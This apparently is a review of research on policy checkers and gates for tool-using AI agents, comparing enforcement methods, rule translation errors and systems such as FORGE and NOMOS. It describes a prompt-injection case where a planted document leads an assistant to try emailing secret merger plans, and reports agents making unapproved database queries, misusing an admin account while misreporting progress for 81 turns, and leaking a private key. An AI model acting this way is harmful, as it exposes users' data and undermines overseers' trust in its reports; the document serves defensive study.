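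The global-order rule doesn't distinguish between these cases. Suppose the agent must process the numbers 4, 7 and 10, using tool_b for even numbers and tool_c for odd ones, and then add up the results. The reference trace calls tool_b, tool_c and tool_b. An agent that handles both even numbers first calls tool_b, tool_b and tool_c. It gets the same total, but by the printed definition it fails the global-order check. A single departure from the reference order anywhere in a 50-call procedure also fails the check, so the low pass rates don't mean that most calls were out of order.

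The evidence that agents answer from memory is weaker. It comes from a separate test in which three models had to find where a function or class was defined in public software projects. A program checked whether every name in an agent's answer had appeared in a file the agent opened. Under the normal prompt, the two larger models were right about half the time, but none of their correct answers passed this check.

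Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the models remembered popular projects from training, but in their detailed results the agents found the right file in 52% of runs on little-known projects and only 24% on famous ones. If memory supplied the answers, the rate should have been higher on the famous projects. Those projects may have been larger and harder to search. The check is also strict, since it fails a correct answer if the agent saw the file in a directory listing but didn't open it.

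### Do longer procedures produce more disorder?

The AgentLTL benchmark provides little evidence that steps go out of order more often in longer procedures. Compliance typically varied by less than five percentage points between the easiest and hardest levels. Accuracy fell somewhat more for the weaker models, for example from 39% to 25% for Gemma-4-26B. Averaging compliance over all six layers could hide a decline in order alone, but the models already broke order rules often in the shorter tasks.

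In other tests, agents mainly failed in longer procedures by stopping too soon. Garigipati and colleagues' network-address experiment had only three steps, but they also ran a stress test with 5 to 50. The agent had to call a list of tools one after another, and each tool returned a statistic about a mobile network. Two general Qwen models were doing much worse by 20 calls. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is better at calling tools, was nearly perfect up to 30 calls but failed much more often at 50.

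A constant error rate can't easily explain such a sudden drop, because at that rate a model that completed 97% of the 30-call procedures would complete about 95% of the 50-call ones. Most failures in the longer procedures were premature stops, in which the agent made the first calls correctly and then ended the run. Garigipati and colleagues counted a run as having the wrong order only if it contained all the required calls, so they would not have counted a run that mixed up a few steps and then stopped.

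Agents may also be more likely to forget small tasks at the end of a procedure. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival game, most agents eventually recovered when the game returned an explicit error, but they did worse on details that triggered no error message. Progress counters seemed to help agents stay on task, though agents sometimes overlooked final steps that had no counter. This suggests that a program that tracks completed steps could reduce omissions even if it never blocks a call.

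The rules in the prompt may also lose influence as the conversation grows. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes runs in which the safety rule appears near the beginning, tens of thousands of tokens before the robot arm reaches the obstacle. The researchers therefore keep the obstacle's position outside the conversation and have a program check the route before the arm moves.

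*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) measured this loss for 12 models in conversations of 5 to 25 turns. Several models gradually stopped obeying a rule not to use bullet points, but all of them continued to obey a rule to begin each answer with a status label. If the same holds for tool calls, agents would be more likely to stop obeying "never refund before confirmation" than "always send a receipt". However, formatting rules test this only indirectly, and one model, Gemma 4 31B, kept obeying both rules.

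*SEQUOR* (2026) found that rule-following dropped by an average of 27% between the first and last turns when users added or replaced rules at random points. Those conversations didn't involve tools either, but they resemble a long customer-service case in that the customer may keep changing what the agent has to do.

### Warning the agent or ending the run

Elkoussy and Perez compared three responses to a violation:

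- In the baseline setting, the agent runs freely and a program scores the trace afterwards.
- Block-and-warn rejects a call that breaks a rule and sends the agent a warning. If the agent's very next call uses the same tool with identical arguments, the program treats it as a deliberate override and runs it.
- Soft-block rejects the call and returns an error. After three violations of the same rule, it ends the run.

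As in Agent-C, neither kind of blocking can enforce a rule that requires some later call.

| Model | Compliance, baseline | Compliance, block-and-warn | Compliance, soft-block | Correct, baseline | Correct, block-and-warn | Correct, soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 51% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43% | 40% | 42% |
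| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 56% | 79% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 83% | 77% | 60% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models and improved global order for all seven. Gemma-4-31B benefited most. Its pass rate for global order rose from 0.292 to 0.911, and the share of runs in which it gave the correct answer rose from 51% to 91%.

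Elkoussy and Perez report that block-and-warn raised accuracy by an average of 1.9 percentage points. But that average depends on large gains by Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Accuracy fell by 2.5 to 23 points for the other five models.

With warnings, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate for exact arguments fell the most, from 96% to 76%, although its pass rate on global-order checks rose from 15% to 66%. The warnings may have disrupted an approach that was producing correct answers. Since the rules for each task came from a single reference trace, some of the blocked calls may also have been harmless departures from that trace.

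Agents rarely repeated a blocked call. Of 62,811 violations of global order under block-and-warn, most of them by Gemma-4-26B, agents repeated the identical call in only 680 cases, or about 1%. The override therefore weakened the rules only slightly, although a developer who must prevent every premature payment can't allow it. An agent that changes its call after a warning may also just try another premature step, much like the airline agent that a gate kept blocking and that didn't find a permitted plan.

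Elkoussy and Perez call soft-block the worst setting for four of the seven models. In their table, it had the lowest compliance for three models and the lowest accuracy for five. All seven were less accurate with soft-block than with no enforcement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 79% with warnings and 33% with soft-block, which suggests that it could often correct its mistakes if the program let it continue.

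The comparison somewhat understates the value of ending a run early. No call in the benchmark can do harm, so stopping can only lose the agent a correct answer. In a bank, stopping might prevent a fourth attempt to send money to the wrong account.

### When stopping leaves a job half done

Stopping a run can also cause harm. Suppose an agent has to move a customer to a later flight. It cancels the old booking, then tries three times to buy the new ticket without first checking the price. A program that ends the run at this point enforces the rule that the agent must check the price before buying, but it leaves the customer without a flight.

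Elkoussy and Perez warn about this problem in multi-step transactions, but couldn't measure it because their arithmetic tools change nothing. They argue that the right response to a violation depends on the task, and might be to block, warn, undo the earlier steps or ask a person to take over.

Undoing the earlier steps is straightforward if they all take place in one database, which can treat them as a single transaction and save all the changes or none. It is harder when the agent has sent an email or paid another company, because restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point doesn't reverse the email or the payment.

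Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a coworker where a file was. The agent renamed its own administrator account after him instead of finding him in the staff directory. It then sent its question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Ending the run earlier would have saved time, but someone would still have had to restore the account's name.

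They also used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs from other agent systems, and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56 of the runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it. In 34 runs, the agents responded to a problem, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but no response removed the error completely. However, the sample contained only failed runs, so it left out any in which a response had solved the problem.

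Restarting after an interruption can repeat an action that already succeeded, such as a payment that went through even though the confirmation never arrived. Wang and colleagues cite two benchmarks from 2026 that measured duplicated actions. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, frontier models duplicated a write that was still in progress, or whose request had arrived twice, in 56% to 74% of episodes.

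A common protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Putting one on every write lowered LIMBO's duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The program should reuse the same key for a retry instead of deriving a new one from the request text, because a language model may word the retry differently, which could change the key.

A developer can avoid some half-finished jobs by having the agent complete all its checks before the first irreversible step. In the flight example, a rule could forbid cancelling the old booking until the agent has reserved a seat on the new flight. If the program then stops the run, the customer still has at least one booking.

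### Training an agent on the compliance score

The compliance score can also serve as a reward in training, so that a model learns to follow procedures without a gate. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 examples from 15 simplified procedures. Each required at most eight calls. The model attempted every example 16 times, and the training method made the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward was:

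*R* = 0.5 *C* + 0.25 *A* + 0.25 *e*^(−*d*)

Here *C* is the compliance score and *A* measures whether the final answer is correct. The distance *d* measures how much the trace differs from the reference trace. A missing, extra or wrong call adds 1, and a call to the right tool with wrong arguments adds 0.5. If an agent uses one wrong argument and makes one extra call, *d* is 1.5 and *e*^(−*d*) is about 0.22. A partly correct run still earns some reward, which helps a weak model that rarely reaches the right answer.

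| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark (360 runs) | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |
| Procedures left out of training (39) | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| New tool names (39) | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |

These are large gains, and the results with new procedures and tool names suggest that the model learned more than a few fixed sequences. On the full benchmark, the trained model averaged 9.1 calls per run, down from 50.5 before training, when it often cycled through the tools without making progress. But some procedures require up to 50 calls, so the trained model may now stop too early on the longest ones.

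The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the compliance score, because the reward also depended on correct answers and similarity to the reference trace. Elkoussy and Perez compared the trained model only with the untrained one. A comparison with a model trained on correct answers alone would have been useful, both here and for KnowAgent.

One procedure remained at 0% accuracy. The results of its outer loop determine how many times an inner loop runs, and each inner-loop result determines which tool comes next. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that the model could not complete enough of this procedure for the reward to guide its learning. They propose training on parts of the procedure first.

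The model did worse on a simpler nested procedure after training. It solved one of seven examples, down from six, and its compliance fell from 0.956 to 0.560. Elkoussy and Perez attribute the earlier success to very short traces that satisfied the rules without carrying out the loop. That explanation is hard to reconcile with six correct answers, though seven examples are too few to be sure.

### Order rules in a simulated bank

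Arithmetic tools make it easy to generate rules and correct answers, but they never fail, return ambiguous results or affect anyone. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four open-weight models in a more realistic setting. The models answered customers of a simulated bank and followed a manual based on European law. Each case had two customer messages, and in most setups the agent could take up to 20 steps.

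The models almost never broke the bank's rules about order, such as identifying a customer before disclosing information or screening a recipient before making a transfer. In sets of 144 episodes where order mattered, Huyut found no violations when the manual was in the prompt and five when the agent had to search for the relevant section. Short cases with a few explicit rules are apparently much easier than a long procedure in which every call has a prescribed place.

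Most of the failures involved dates. For example, agents let customers withdraw from a loan after the 14-day limit, or refunded a disputed payment more than 13 months old.

Blocking worked better here than in the AgentLTL benchmark. A second call to the same model reviewed each message and each action that would change something, and gave a reason whenever it blocked one. This reduced the share of cases with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4%. The agents failed to do something they should have done in 1.4% of cases with the reviewer and 1.6% without it, so the reviewer didn't make them too cautious. Adding the reviewer required about 1.8 times as many input tokens. It didn't help with the 14-day limit, probably because it made the same mistake as the agents in counting the days. A few lines of ordinary code could count them correctly.

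## Who writes the rules, and what happens when they are wrong?

Researchers usually write action rules by hand, or have a language model draft them and then correct the draft. Models can do much of this work, but enforcing their rules unchecked is risky. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in NOMOS, their system for turning written policies into gates, 8 of the 14 airline rules it produced could not work.

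A wrong rule can be too loose and let forbidden calls through, or too strict and block correct ones. People tend to notice when a rule is too strict, because customers complain and the log fills with rejections. A rule that is too loose is harder to notice, because the forbidden call returns a normal result.

### From a policy sentence to a rule

The airline policy in τ-bench lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, an economy ticket needs travel insurance. The agent must also get the customer's explicit confirmation. To turn this passage into a rule, a developer has to:

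1. Find the tool that the passage governs, which is cancel_reservation.
2. Split the passage into separate conditions. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, split it into three: the time limit or airline cancellation, the insurance, and the confirmation.
3. Work out which fact each condition depends on, and where the program can find it.
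4. Write each condition as code or as a formula, including what happens if the fact is missing.

Encoding a policy as rules can lose some of its meaning. "Explicit confirmation", for example, is ambiguous. In the NOMOS experiments, 66.3% of the unguarded agent's airline writes broke the encoded policy if each change needed its own "yes", compared with 36.8% if one "yes" could cover several.

A rule can also omit an exception. The NOMOS gate that blocked permitted cabin upgrades got its rule from a sentence forbidding changes to basic-economy flights, but another clause permits cabin changes. The model extracted rules clause by clause, which is probably why it missed the connection.

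A rule may need a fact that the system doesn't store, such as the customer's reason for cancelling. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) used GPT-4o to read such facts from the conversation before each check. *VeriGuard* (2025) also uses a language model to fill in a rule's arguments. Even an exact rule can then give the wrong result if the model misreads the facts.

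### A rule that never blocks anything

Winston and colleagues translated the airline policy into formulas for Z3, the solver that Agent-C also uses. Before each tool call, their program gives Z3 these formulas, the known facts, and the statement that the policy permits the call. The tool runs if Z3 finds that all of these can be true at once.

Let *W* mean that the customer booked within the past 24 hours, and *C* that the policy permits the cancellation. One draft translated the time limit as:

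*W* ⇒ *C*

This formula can never block a cancellation by itself, even though it looks like the policy. If the customer booked 13 days ago, *W* is false, and an implication with a false condition holds whether *C* is true or not. The solver can then set *C* to true, and the cancellation goes ahead.

The rule has to run in the other direction. If *A*, *B* and *I* stand for the other grounds (the airline cancelled, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the reason), the correct form is:

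*C* ⇒ (*W* ∨ *A* ∨ *B* ∨ *I*)

When all four grounds are false, *C* can't be true, so the program blocks the call. People who read "you can cancel within 24 hours" usually understand that other cancellations need another reason, but a formula has to state this explicitly.

A missing fact can also make the correct formula allow calls it should block. If the program doesn't give the solver a value for *I*, the solver may treat the insurance as applying. Winston and colleagues therefore list the facts that the program must supply for each tool before the check.

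### Rules that block too much

Yu and colleagues found several opposite mistakes in rules extracted by Gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model:

| Policy requirement | Rule the model produced | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's agent must authenticate the customer first. | Block every tool until the customer is authenticated. | The rule also blocks the two lookups that authenticate customers, so the agent can't do anything. |
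| An airline's agent must get confirmation before changing a booking. | Require confirmation for eight read-only tools as well. | The agent has to ask permission to check a flight's status. |
| A phone company's agent must check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. | Block payment requests while a bill is overdue. | The rule blocks the permitted requests and allows the forbidden ones. |

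The phone company's rule is both too strict and too loose. Yu and colleagues caught all three mistakes before using the rules in their main tests, but the rules still had gaps. With the final shop rules, the share of writes that broke the encoded policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Of the 40 remaining violations, 21 concerned requirements that had no rule, such as where a refund may go. Another 14 broke the confirmation requirement, mainly because the confirmation rule didn't cover the tool for changing a customer's address.

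### Experts against GPT-4 in KnowAgent

Zhu and colleagues compared their hand-written rules with rules from GPT-4, using the same actions in both cases:

| Llama 2 model | Task | Score with hand-written rules | Score with GPT-4's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | HotpotQA | 33.47 | 25.22 |
| 7B | ALFWorld | 20.15 | 18.66 |
| 13B | HotpotQA | 39.26 | 25.72 |
| 13B | ALFWorld | 52.24 | 51.49 |

On ALFWorld, the scores with GPT-4's rules and with hand-written rules differ by only one or two tasks out of 134. The two sets of rules were very similar, perhaps because both describe familiar physical facts, such as having to open a closed cupboard before taking something out. These scores are lower than KnowAgent's main results (58.71 on unseen tasks with the 13B model), and Zhu and colleagues don't explain why.

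On HotpotQA, GPT-4's rules lowered the 13B model's score by more than 13 points, probably because they contained fewer cycles, meaning fewer ways to repeat an action or return to an earlier one. The hand-written rules let the agent search again after a search. It needs to do this to look up two hospitals in turn, for example, and may otherwise have to answer with half of the evidence.

KnowAgent never blocks a call, so strict rules can cause harm only through the prompt and through the training filter, which would discard more of the useful examples.

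Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4's HotpotQA rules more favorably than the results in their table suggest. They write that these rules match the hand-written ones on simpler questions and do worse on complex ones, but the table contains only averages. If the 13B model had scored as well on the easy questions with GPT-4's rules as with the hand-written ones, its average on the medium and hard questions with GPT-4's rules would have been about 15. ReAct scored about 22 on those questions without any rules or training.

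GPT-4 also helped produce the hand-written rules. Zhu and colleagues report that experts supplied task knowledge, GPT-4 drafted actions and rules, people removed the redundant ones, and GPT-4 then produced the final rules. They acknowledge that this still took a lot of manual work. The GPT-4 version they used dates from June 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

### Claude's rules for Agent-C

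A newer model did much better at writing rules for Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the shop's policy, tool descriptions, the rule format and an example rule. They then ran Qwen3-8B on τ-bench's ordinary shop tasks with the rules Claude wrote. Compliance was 100% and utility was 42.11%, the same as with the hand-written rules.

This is encouraging, but the test was limited to one small agent and cooperative customers. Kamath and colleagues don't report results with Claude's rules on the tasks where customers ask for forbidden actions.

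Such customers might expose a gap in one of the printed rules. The hand-written rule for reading a customer's details requires an earlier lookup that returned the same customer. Claude's version, as printed, seems to accept any successful lookup by email, which would let an agent identify one customer and then read another's details. Kamath and colleagues consider both versions correct, and other rules may prevent this.

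Claude's version also contains six extra Before rules, which require the agent to read the customer's details before cancelling, returning or changing an order. But it joins them with "or", so only one of the six has to hold. Since a Before rule holds if the agent never calls the tool it restricts, the extra rules have no effect unless the agent uses all six tools in one run.

### Turning a policy document into guards

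Zwerdling and colleagues automated the whole process in ToolGuard, which produces a Python function to check each tool's calls:

1. A language model goes through the policy and lists the requirements that apply to each tool, with references to the original text.
2. It looks for requirements it missed, splits complex ones and merges duplicates. It sets aside any that the program couldn't check with the available information.
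3. It writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests for each requirement.
4. An expert can review the results on a screen that highlights which parts of the policy the rules don't yet cover.
5. A model turns the examples into tests and writes code for each requirement. It revises the code until all the tests pass or it reaches a limit.

Zwerdling and colleagues evaluated the stages separately. On average, GPT-4o found 77% of the policy passages relevant to a tool, and 88% of the passages it selected were relevant. Accuracy fell when they added irrelevant policy text, which is a concern because real company policies are often much longer than the benchmark's.

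They also wrote 61 tests by hand for the six tools that change the database. Code from GPT-4.1 passed an average of 82% of the tests when people had matched the policy to the tools, and 75% when GPT-4o had. Failures were more common on permitted calls than on forbidden ones, often because faulty code stopped the check before it finished.

Finally, they tried the guards on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The average success rate rose from 45% to 68.5%. The agent succeeded in all ten attempts on 11 tasks, up from 5. Reminding the agent of the policy before each action, instead of using the guards, raised the number of such tasks only from 5 to 6.

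However, these tasks are poor at revealing overly strict rules, because an agent that refuses too readily can still do well on them. Kang and colleagues also report that the public version of the guards has no access to the conversation, although Zwerdling and colleagues describe it as one of the inputs. Without the conversation, a guard can't check whether the customer agreed.

The generated tests can also miss a misreading of the policy, because the model may write the same misreading into both the examples and the code, and every test will pass.

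### Four attempts at a translation

Winston and colleagues tried four ways of producing their formulas:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask a model to write the formulas directly | Syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules |
| Return the solver's error messages to the model for repair | 50 to 60 lines that ran but omitted many requirements |
| Use Amazon's Automated Reasoning tool | About 600 lines, with about 95% of the policy covered according to a language model, but many rules too loose |
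| Add special instructions to the Amazon tool, then correct the result by hand | The version they used |

The useless 24-hour rule came from the third method. The 95% coverage figure did not reveal the problem, because a requirement can count as covered even if its formula blocks nothing.

They tested the final version on τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks, with four attempts at each. GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. With the checker, the share of the agent's writes that were invalid fell from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct writes. Task success rose slightly.

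The agent was also more consistent when it used the checker. With the checker, the share of tasks solved in all four attempts was 26% lower than the single-attempt success rate, compared with 40% lower without it.

Even these results may be somewhat optimistic. Winston and colleagues found some of the loose rules by running the benchmark, repaired them, and then reported results on the same benchmark. *Soteria* (2026), which took a few hours to encode each benchmark's policy, also corrected wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing its results. This is a sensible way to improve rules for actual use, but a fair test would then need new tasks.

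### Testing rules before use

NOMOS has the most thorough published checks for rules drafted by a model. The model extracts rules from the policy five times, and ordinary code looks for structural mistakes in all the drafts:

- The rule blocks the only tools that could satisfy its condition.
- No available tool could ever satisfy the condition.
- The rule reads an argument that the tool doesn't have.
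- A confirmation rule covers tools that only read data.
- The rule applies to all tools, although its condition is specific to some of them.

The program repaired or rejected 29 of 79 draft rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. A frontier model's drafts contained two of the same kinds of mistake, so developers still need these checks when they use a stronger model.

Rules that pass individually can still conflict. For example, one rule might require the refund agent to read an order before asking for confirmation, while another requires confirmation before reading the order. The agent could then do neither. NOMOS doesn't detect such pairs.

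The next test applies the rules to old transcripts from an agent without a gate. A rule that would have blocked most of a tool's calls in successful runs is probably wrong. The phone company's inverted rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests (96%), above the 90% threshold NOMOS uses. The test doesn't call a model, so it costs almost nothing.

But the rule against cabin upgrades passed both tests because it named a real tool and argument, and it blocked too few calls in successful runs to reach the threshold. Examples written directly from the policy, such as a permitted upgrade on a basic-economy ticket, would have been a better test.

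With the checks in place, rules drafted by a model can work as well as hand-written ones. Yu and colleagues compared three sets on the airline tasks, using the same agent and gate:

| Source of the rules | Number of rules | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | None | 39.2% |
| Hand-written | 16 | 42.8% |
| Frontier model | 14 | 46.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10 | 47.6% |

The rules Gemma wrote scored higher than the hand-written ones, but the difference is barely statistically significant and doesn't prove that Gemma's rules reflect the policy more accurately. A smaller set of rules can score higher even if it leaves out requirements, because it is less likely to block correct calls.

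So a person should still compare the rules with the policy. Winston and colleagues conclude that only manual review can show whether a translation is complete. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), also relies partly on manual review.

### Keeping the rules current

These studies all used fixed policies, so there is little evidence on how well rule sets work after policies or tools change. If the airline extends its cancellation period from 24 to 48 hours, the gate will keep rejecting the newly allowed cancellations until someone updates the rule. If the airline instead adds a tool for cancelling group bookings, the existing rules won't cover it, and the gate can let forbidden cancellations through.

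NOMOS makes some of this work easier. Each rule includes the policy sentence it came from, so a reviewer can find the rules that a new version affects. Recompiling the whole airline policy takes 40 model calls, which cost about a dollar with the frontier model. The developer can then repeat the tests, as long as the saved examples and transcripts still match the new policy and tools.

The gate also repeats most of the structural checks, though not the check on arguments, whenever it loads rules. This can catch mistakes in rules that someone has edited by hand, but the automatic repair can also remove a rule that is still needed. If the shop renames its authentication tools and nobody updates the gate's list, the gate will find no tool that can satisfy the authentication rule, so it will drop the rule and start without it. For a rule that protects customers' data or money, it would be safer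 for the gate to refuse to start until someone has looked at the problem.

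## What does a working checker leave undetected?

A checker with correct rules and no bugs can still miss a permitted action that doesn't serve the task, a required step the agent never takes, a false or outdated fact, or an effect outside the calls it checks. Some newer systems narrow these gaps by recording where an agent's information came from as well as which calls it made. Badly written rules cause further failures.

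### Permitted actions that fail the task

An agent can follow every rule and still do the wrong thing, such as moving a flight to Tuesday when the customer asked for Monday. KnowAgent's wrong answers after valid actions were failures of this kind.

Strong models also fail tasks in which the checker blocks nothing. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Real-World Agentic Systems*, ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench with a checker called FORGE. On the airline tasks, FORGE never blocked a call for 117 of the 150 model-task combinations, yet the agents failed 15% of those runs. On the shop tasks, it never blocked a call for 270 of the 342 combinations, and the agents failed 11% of those runs. The simulated customer or the benchmark may have caused some of these failures, but better enforcement of the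 same rules would not have prevented any of them.

### Required steps that never happen

A gate can't make an agent take a later step, such as reading a file back after writing it to confirm the result.

*Soteria* deals with this by having the agent submit a plan before it acts. The program checks that the required follow-up happens on every path the plan could take to finish, and checks again for missing steps at the end. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tool-using tasks, the best unguarded model completed 30.2% of the tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria, four models broke none of the rules it covered, but they completed only 9.3% to 18.6% of the tasks.

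Missing steps can also be the main safety problem. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) examined runs by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 on SusVibes, a programming benchmark that scores safety separately from whether the code works. Among the runs with working code, most safety failures came from a protective step the agent left out. For example, even a checker that caught every forbidden action would not detect that an agent had written a working login page without limiting password attempts.

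### False and stale facts

A shop might allow a refund once the warehouse has marked the returned parcel as "received". If a worker scans an empty box as received, the checker reads the database correctly and still allows the refund. In Agent-C, the false record could come from the model itself, because the model recorded whether the customer had confirmed.

The checker may also rely on a wrong or incomplete description of what a tool does. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool described only as writing a file. Its code also logs the file's size to a metrics service, which could be a problem if the file belongs to a confidential project. They propose automatically analysing the tool's code to list its effects, so the checker doesn't have to rely on the description.

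A checker can assign probabilities to doubtful facts. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) uses logical rules to work out how those probabilities affect a conclusion, such as whether a result contains sensitive data. Someone still has to estimate the initial probabilities and decide how much risk is acceptable.

A fact can also change after the agent checks it but before the agent acts on it. For example, the price on a web page may rise before the agent buys the item. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied these "time-of-check to time-of-use" flaws in language agents. One of its remedies is a monitor that watches for risky pairs of calls, which GPT-4o identified in advance from the tool descriptions. Another merges the check and the action into one tool, so there is less time for the fact to change. Combined with rewritten prompts, these measures reduced the share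 of traces with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

The last gap is that a checker can't stop an effect that comes about by a route it doesn't watch.

### Why a list of past calls can be too little

Suppose an agent reads a confidential report and later emails someone outside the company. The trace shows that the agent read the report first, but not whether the email contains anything from it. A rule based only on the order of calls must either block all outside email after the report, including harmless messages, or allow it and risk a leak.

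Checking each tool separately doesn't help, because each call may be within the agent's permissions. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "permission laundering". Its system labels each piece of data with the places it may go. When a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only to places that all of them allow. If one document may go to colleagues or a backup and another may go to customers or a backup, a summary of both may go only to the backup. The method covers only data movements that the system can see, and it relies on the tools' descriptions being accurate.

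Such leaks don't require an attacker. In an example from Adam and colleagues, a user asks an agent to copy a configuration file from another project and later to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, so the agent publishes that too. They observed this with Claude Haiku 4.5. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a similar case with a database tool and a GitHub tool. It allows each tool to be used separately but blocks the GitHub update when database records would flow into it.

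A list is also a poor record of several agents working at once, because the order of their calls gives little evidence of which agent influenced which.

### FORGE's graph of influences

Palumbo and colleagues first released their paper in February 2026 as *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, and called the system PCAS. They later renamed it FORGE and revised the experiments, most recently in October.

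FORGE records a run as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means the first influenced the second. When the agent proposes an action, FORGE follows the arrows backwards to find everything that influenced it, directly or indirectly. Palumbo and colleagues call this history the backward slice.

The rules are in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known ones. Two rules are enough to trace influence over any number of steps:

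- Depends(*x*, *y*) holds if there is an arrow from *y* to *x*.
- Depends(*x*, *y*) also holds if *x* depends on some event *z* and there is an arrow from *y* to *z*.

The second rule refers to itself, so it can follow a chain of any length. Other rules pass labels along these chains. An event is labeled untrusted if it results from reading an untrusted file or depends on another untrusted event. FORGE runs an action only if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it.

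### An email that depends on a secret

In the main example, a company's assistant can read files and send email. A user asks it to summarise a document about another firm, but the document contains hidden instructions to send out secret merger plans. Planting instructions in text that an agent will read, in order to take control of it, is called prompt injection.

| Event | Influenced by | Untrusted? | Contains or depends on a secret? |
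|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user asks for the summary | Nothing earlier | No | No |
| 2. A tool returns the document | 1 | Yes | No |
| 3. A tool returns the merger plans | 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The agent proposes an email to an outside address | 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes |

FORGE's rule blocks any email to an outside address if the email depends on both untrusted and sensitive data. The agent can therefore read both files, but the rule blocks the email and returns the reason to the agent. The block doesn't depend on detecting the hidden instructions or on how persuasive they are.

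Palumbo and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1-mini. When the only protection was a prompt telling the agent not to send secrets out, it sent the plans in all five trials. With the rule in place, it tried to send them six times over five trials, and FORGE blocked every attempt. In a harmless task, the agent emailed a summary of a quarterly report to a colleague in every trial, with and without FORGE. These results are only a demonstration because they come from five trials with one small model.

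Within one conversation, the graph can be nearly as coarse as a list. FORGE can't detect which parts of its input a language model used, so it treats each reply as depending on all of the messages the model received. After an agent has read a secret, the graph marks everything it writes in the same conversation as depending on that secret, including an unrelated email about lunch.

The graph is more useful when several agents have separate conversations. Palumbo and colleagues also tested MALADE, a group of five agents that assesses whether drugs affect particular health outcomes. Before an agent queries a database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it must get approval within its own session. The graph lets FORGE reject an approval obtained in another session, which a simple "approval before query" rule would accept. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs,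 and with it they made none. All 15 answers were correct in both cases, so FORGE improved compliance but not task success.

### What FORGE has to trust

Palumbo and colleagues prove that FORGE enforces the policy correctly, provided that the surrounding system meets certain conditions:

- Every action passes through FORGE before it runs.
- The graph contains all the relevant events and influences when FORGE makes its decision.
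- Facts from outside the graph, such as an employee's role or a file's security level, are correct.
- The policy expresses what its author intended.
- Nobody has tampered with FORGE or with the computers and network it runs on.

FORGE treats the models, the tools' output and any outside text as untrusted. Its guarantee holds even if the model reasons badly or follows an attacker's instructions.

The first condition is the hardest to meet in practice, because developers have to connect FORGE to each agent framework they use. The second can fail if a program starts several tasks at once and FORGE doesn't record all their messages. FORGE might then allow an email because it has no record that the agent had read a secret.

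The third condition is hard to meet when a rule depends on what a text means. In one deployment, an assistant is allowed to tell a manager when an employee is free but not why the employee is busy. FORGE uses a language model to check whether the reply gives a reason, such as a doctor's appointment. If the model misses one, FORGE delivers the private information even though its rule is correct and its code works as designed. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how often this would happen if someone were trying to fool the model.

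### How much did FORGE improve customer service?

The answer depends heavily on the version of the paper. The success rates below are averages over three models. Those for October combine Palumbo and colleagues' results for tasks with and without blocked calls.

| Version | Tasks | Success without the checker | Success with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, as PCAS | A small selection | 48% | 93% |
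| A later revision, as FORGE | Six selected tasks | 58% | 98% |
| October 2026 | All 50 airline tasks | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| October 2026 | All 114 shop tasks | 86.3% | 87.4% |

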